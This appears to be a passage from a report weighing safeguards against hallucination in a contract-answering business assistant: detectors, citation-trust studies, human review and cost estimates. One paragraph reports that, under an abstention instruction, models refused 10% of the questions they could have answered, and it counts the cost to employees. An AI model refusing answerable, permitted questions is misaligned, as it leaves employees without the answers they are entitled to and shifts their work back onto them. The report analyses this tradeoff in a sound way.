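A live check has to finish while the employee is still willing to wait. Long contracts make this difficult because many fast detectors can process only about 8,000 tokens. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Faithful*, built one that processes 32,000 and marks the unsupported words in an answer. They tested it on 337 answers about stories, articles and government reports that averaged about 17,500 tokens. It found 55% of the hallucinations, while a version limited to 8,000 tokens found 6%. The check took 11 milliseconds for a text of 8,000 tokens and 63 milliseconds for one of 24,000. Stopping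 after 16 of the model's 22 layers cut the time for the 24,000-token text to 47 milliseconds, but lowered F1 on a validation set from 95.5% to 92.8%.

The detector is fast enough, but its accuracy is a problem. It missed 45% of the hallucinations, and its F1 of 0.50 on the long documents implies that more than half of its flags were false alarms. The comparison with the shorter version may also make the detector look better than it is. A detector that can't see the supporting clause should flag too much rather than too little, but cutting the input to 8,000 tokens may have removed some answers entirely, because the answer comes last. The hallucinations were also planted, which can make them easier to find than natural ones.

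Yu, Xing and Han (2026), in *LatentAudit*, take a different approach and look inside the model that writes the answer. As the model works, it represents each token as a long list of numbers. LatentAudit averages these lists over the most important tokens in the answer to get a single list, a. It converts the retrieved passages into a list of the same length, d, and calculates

distance = √((a − d)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − d))

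Σ describes how the numbers vary across a small set of calibration examples. The distance gives more weight to a gap in a direction where the numbers normally vary little. If the distance exceeds a threshold, LatentAudit flags the answer. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B on medical research questions. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method | Time per answer | AUC |
|---|---|---|
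| LatentAudit | 0.77 milliseconds | 0.942 |
| GPT-4o as judge | About 5.3 seconds | 0.948 |
| Comparison with ten repeated answers | About 28.5 seconds | 0.871 |

The researchers created the hallucinations in this test by replacing the passages with contradictory ones. Partly supported answers were harder to detect. On questions that required several facts, the AUC for telling them from fully supported answers fell to 0.84 for one model, Qwen 2.5. The supplier answer is partly supported, since its notice period is correct but its fee is invented. LatentAudit also works only with open-weight models.

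Both of these methods check faithfulness. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, instead estimate the probability that a claim is true:

P(true) = P(supported) × P(true | supported) + P(unsupported) × P(true | unsupported)

A method called FRANQ estimates how likely each claim in an answer is to be true. A small model estimates the probability that the passages support the claim. FRANQ combines this with the probability that the claim is true if the passages support it and the probability that it is true if they don't. In long answers, these last two come from the probability the language model assigns to the claim's words, with the passages in the prompt for the supported case and without them for the unsupported one. A few hundred labelled claims are enough to calibrate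 the scores. The method added 1.7 seconds to an answer that took 2.2 seconds.

Fadeeva and colleagues measured how well the scores can be used to reject wrong answers, on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. For Llama 3 8B, FRANQ scored 0.54 on short factual questions, against 0.53 for the best existing method, and 0.18 on long answers, against 0.14. The gains are small, and 0.18 is a poor score for deciding which answers an employee may see.

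For private contracts, the formula has a more serious problem: it can rate an invented term as probably true because similar terms are common in other contracts. Suppose the invented exit fee has a 10% chance of being supported, and the model's estimate that the fee is real is 95% if it is supported and 60% if it isn't. The formula then gives a fee that doesn't exist a 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.6, or about 64%, probability of being real. Calibrating on the company's own contracts would lower the 60%, but a strict faithfulness check is simpler and safer here.

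### Whether readers open the sources

Many companies rely on the employee to make the final check by following a citation. The experiments on this are discouraging.

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Answers without citations averaged 7.73, those with one citation 8.10, and those with five 8.17. The increase is real but small, about a sixth of a standard deviation. Some participants got random citations taken from other people's questions. After adjustment for age, education and similar factors, valid citations raised trust by 0.39 points and random ones by only about 0.13.

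Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a larger experiment in which 4,927 US adults rated AI search results on subjects such as inflation and vaccines. Reference links significantly increased trust, and broken or invented links did so as much as valid ones. The two studies' results probably differ because readers can tell from the address that a link from someone else's question is out of place, while an invented link can look entirely relevant. A business assistant's citation of the wrong clause in the right contract is more like an invented link.

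Few readers would notice the difference, because few check the sources. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots but did not mention the references to them. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) tracked what a panel of Google users did when an AI Overview appeared.

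| Study | What counted as looking | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Moving the mouse over a citation to see its address | 9.8% of answers with citations |
| Ouyang and Narechania | Clicking a reference in ChatGPT, which had the highest rate | About 12% |
| *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* | Clicking a source cited in the overview | 1% of visits |

Most web searches are trivial, so the 1% probably understates how often employees would check an answer about a contract. The students' behaviour is more worrying because their task was to assess accuracy.

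Most chatbot users say they check answers at least some of the time. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,000 US users, of whom 39 said they never verified answers and 14 said they always did. The researchers also tested warning labels on 5,151 adults, who each saw one chatbot answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Labels for confidence and sources changed trust and perceived accuracy only slightly. In separate interviews with eight users, one took "high confidence" to mean that the system had already double-checked the answer. Interviewees preferred an excerpt from the source because it saved them from finding the relevant part themselves.

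### How AI advice affects reviewers

A trained reviewer who has to check every answer should do better than a casual reader, but the reviewer's accuracy depends on what they see. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, recruited people online to judge the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. An AI fact-checker judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, and a majority vote of the people judged 80.6% correctly. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI only 60.5%.

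Sending only those 280 to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, or to 91.3% when the people also saw the evidence the AI had found. Showing them the AI's verdict, explanation and confidence as well made them rely too much on the AI. Even the evidence stopped helping as they gained practice, so a company should repeat such a test after its reviewers have gained experience.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found a similar pattern on 122 items where the AI had low confidence. Seeing the AI's top two answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the AI was right. When it was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

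In the most encouraging study, *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) gave 66 law students court files averaging about 55 pages, from cases where a debt buyer wanted a judgment against someone who hadn't responded. Each student had up to ten minutes per file to decide whether it met seven legal requirements. Half also saw an AI recommendation for each requirement, with quotations that software had matched to the file. Those students were 5.3 percentage points more accurate than the rest and took 25.9% less time. They made 62% fewer errors on one requirement, checking the balance when the original lender wrote off the debt.

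Students working with the AI caught most of its mistakes, but accepted a few that students working alone had avoided. For the date of the last payment, students alone were right 78% of the time, the AI alone 87%, and the two together 88%.

This helps explain why an AI verdict was useful to the law students and harmful in the Google experiment. The students saw recommendations on every file, most of them correct, while Jain and colleagues looked mainly at cases where the AI had low confidence. A queue of flagged answers is much more like the Google experiment. Reviewers should see the answer and the relevant passages first, and the detector's verdict only after they have decided. Mixing in some unflagged answers would also stop them from assuming that everything in the queue is wrong.

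Reviewers also need to know the true error rate. Lijo tested this with an AI reviewer that checked AI-written briefs, each containing nine figures from company filings. When the prompt gave an error rate ten times too low, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per brief, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of the briefs instead of none. The test used a single model following stated costs, so it doesn't show how people would react. But a company that tells its reviewers the assistant is "99% accurate" takes the same risk.

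### Other safeguards and what they cost

Quoting the exact source passage has the best evidence behind it. The law students' assistant worked this way, and so does the Bloomberg system that extracts and checks passages before it writes an answer. Kabra and colleagues report that the extra step raised the average response time from about 10 seconds to 12. During five months of live use by more than 200 employees, helpfulness ratings were 28% higher than for the earlier assistant, although other changes may have contributed.

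The method suits answers that can be quoted directly from a document, but it works poorly for calculations, such as what the company will pay during the notice period. A genuine quotation can also be out of date, like the old 90-day clause.

Letting the model decline to answer costs less to set up, but it creates work for employees. In the 50-question test of an abstention instruction, the models refused 10% of the questions they could have answered. If the company's assistant did the same with 8,000 answerable questions a month, employees would have to find 800 answers by hand, at a cost of $8,000. The refusals would be worth that if they prevented more than 16 harmful errors at $500 each. A refusal that links to the most relevant passage would save employees time compared with a bare "I don't know".

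A company can also have a person answer questions on the riskiest subjects. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 questions concern contract terms and account for half of the 180 harmful errors. Sending them to a contract manager at $25 each costs $12,500 and avoids an expected loss of $45,000. The evidence for this is weaker than for quotation because it rests on arithmetic, not an experiment. The software must also recognize which questions to send. A filter that looks for words such as "contract" or "notice" would miss a question about how to "get out of the deal".

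Sampling live answers shows whether the other safeguards still work, although it can't protect an employee who has already acted on one. Reviewing 200 answers that the detector passed takes about ten hours and costs $600. If the detector performs as assumed and the reviewers catch every hallucination, they will find about nine answers that contain one. Finding twenty would suggest that the detector is missing roughly twice as many as expected, and that the company should have people check more answers until it knows why.
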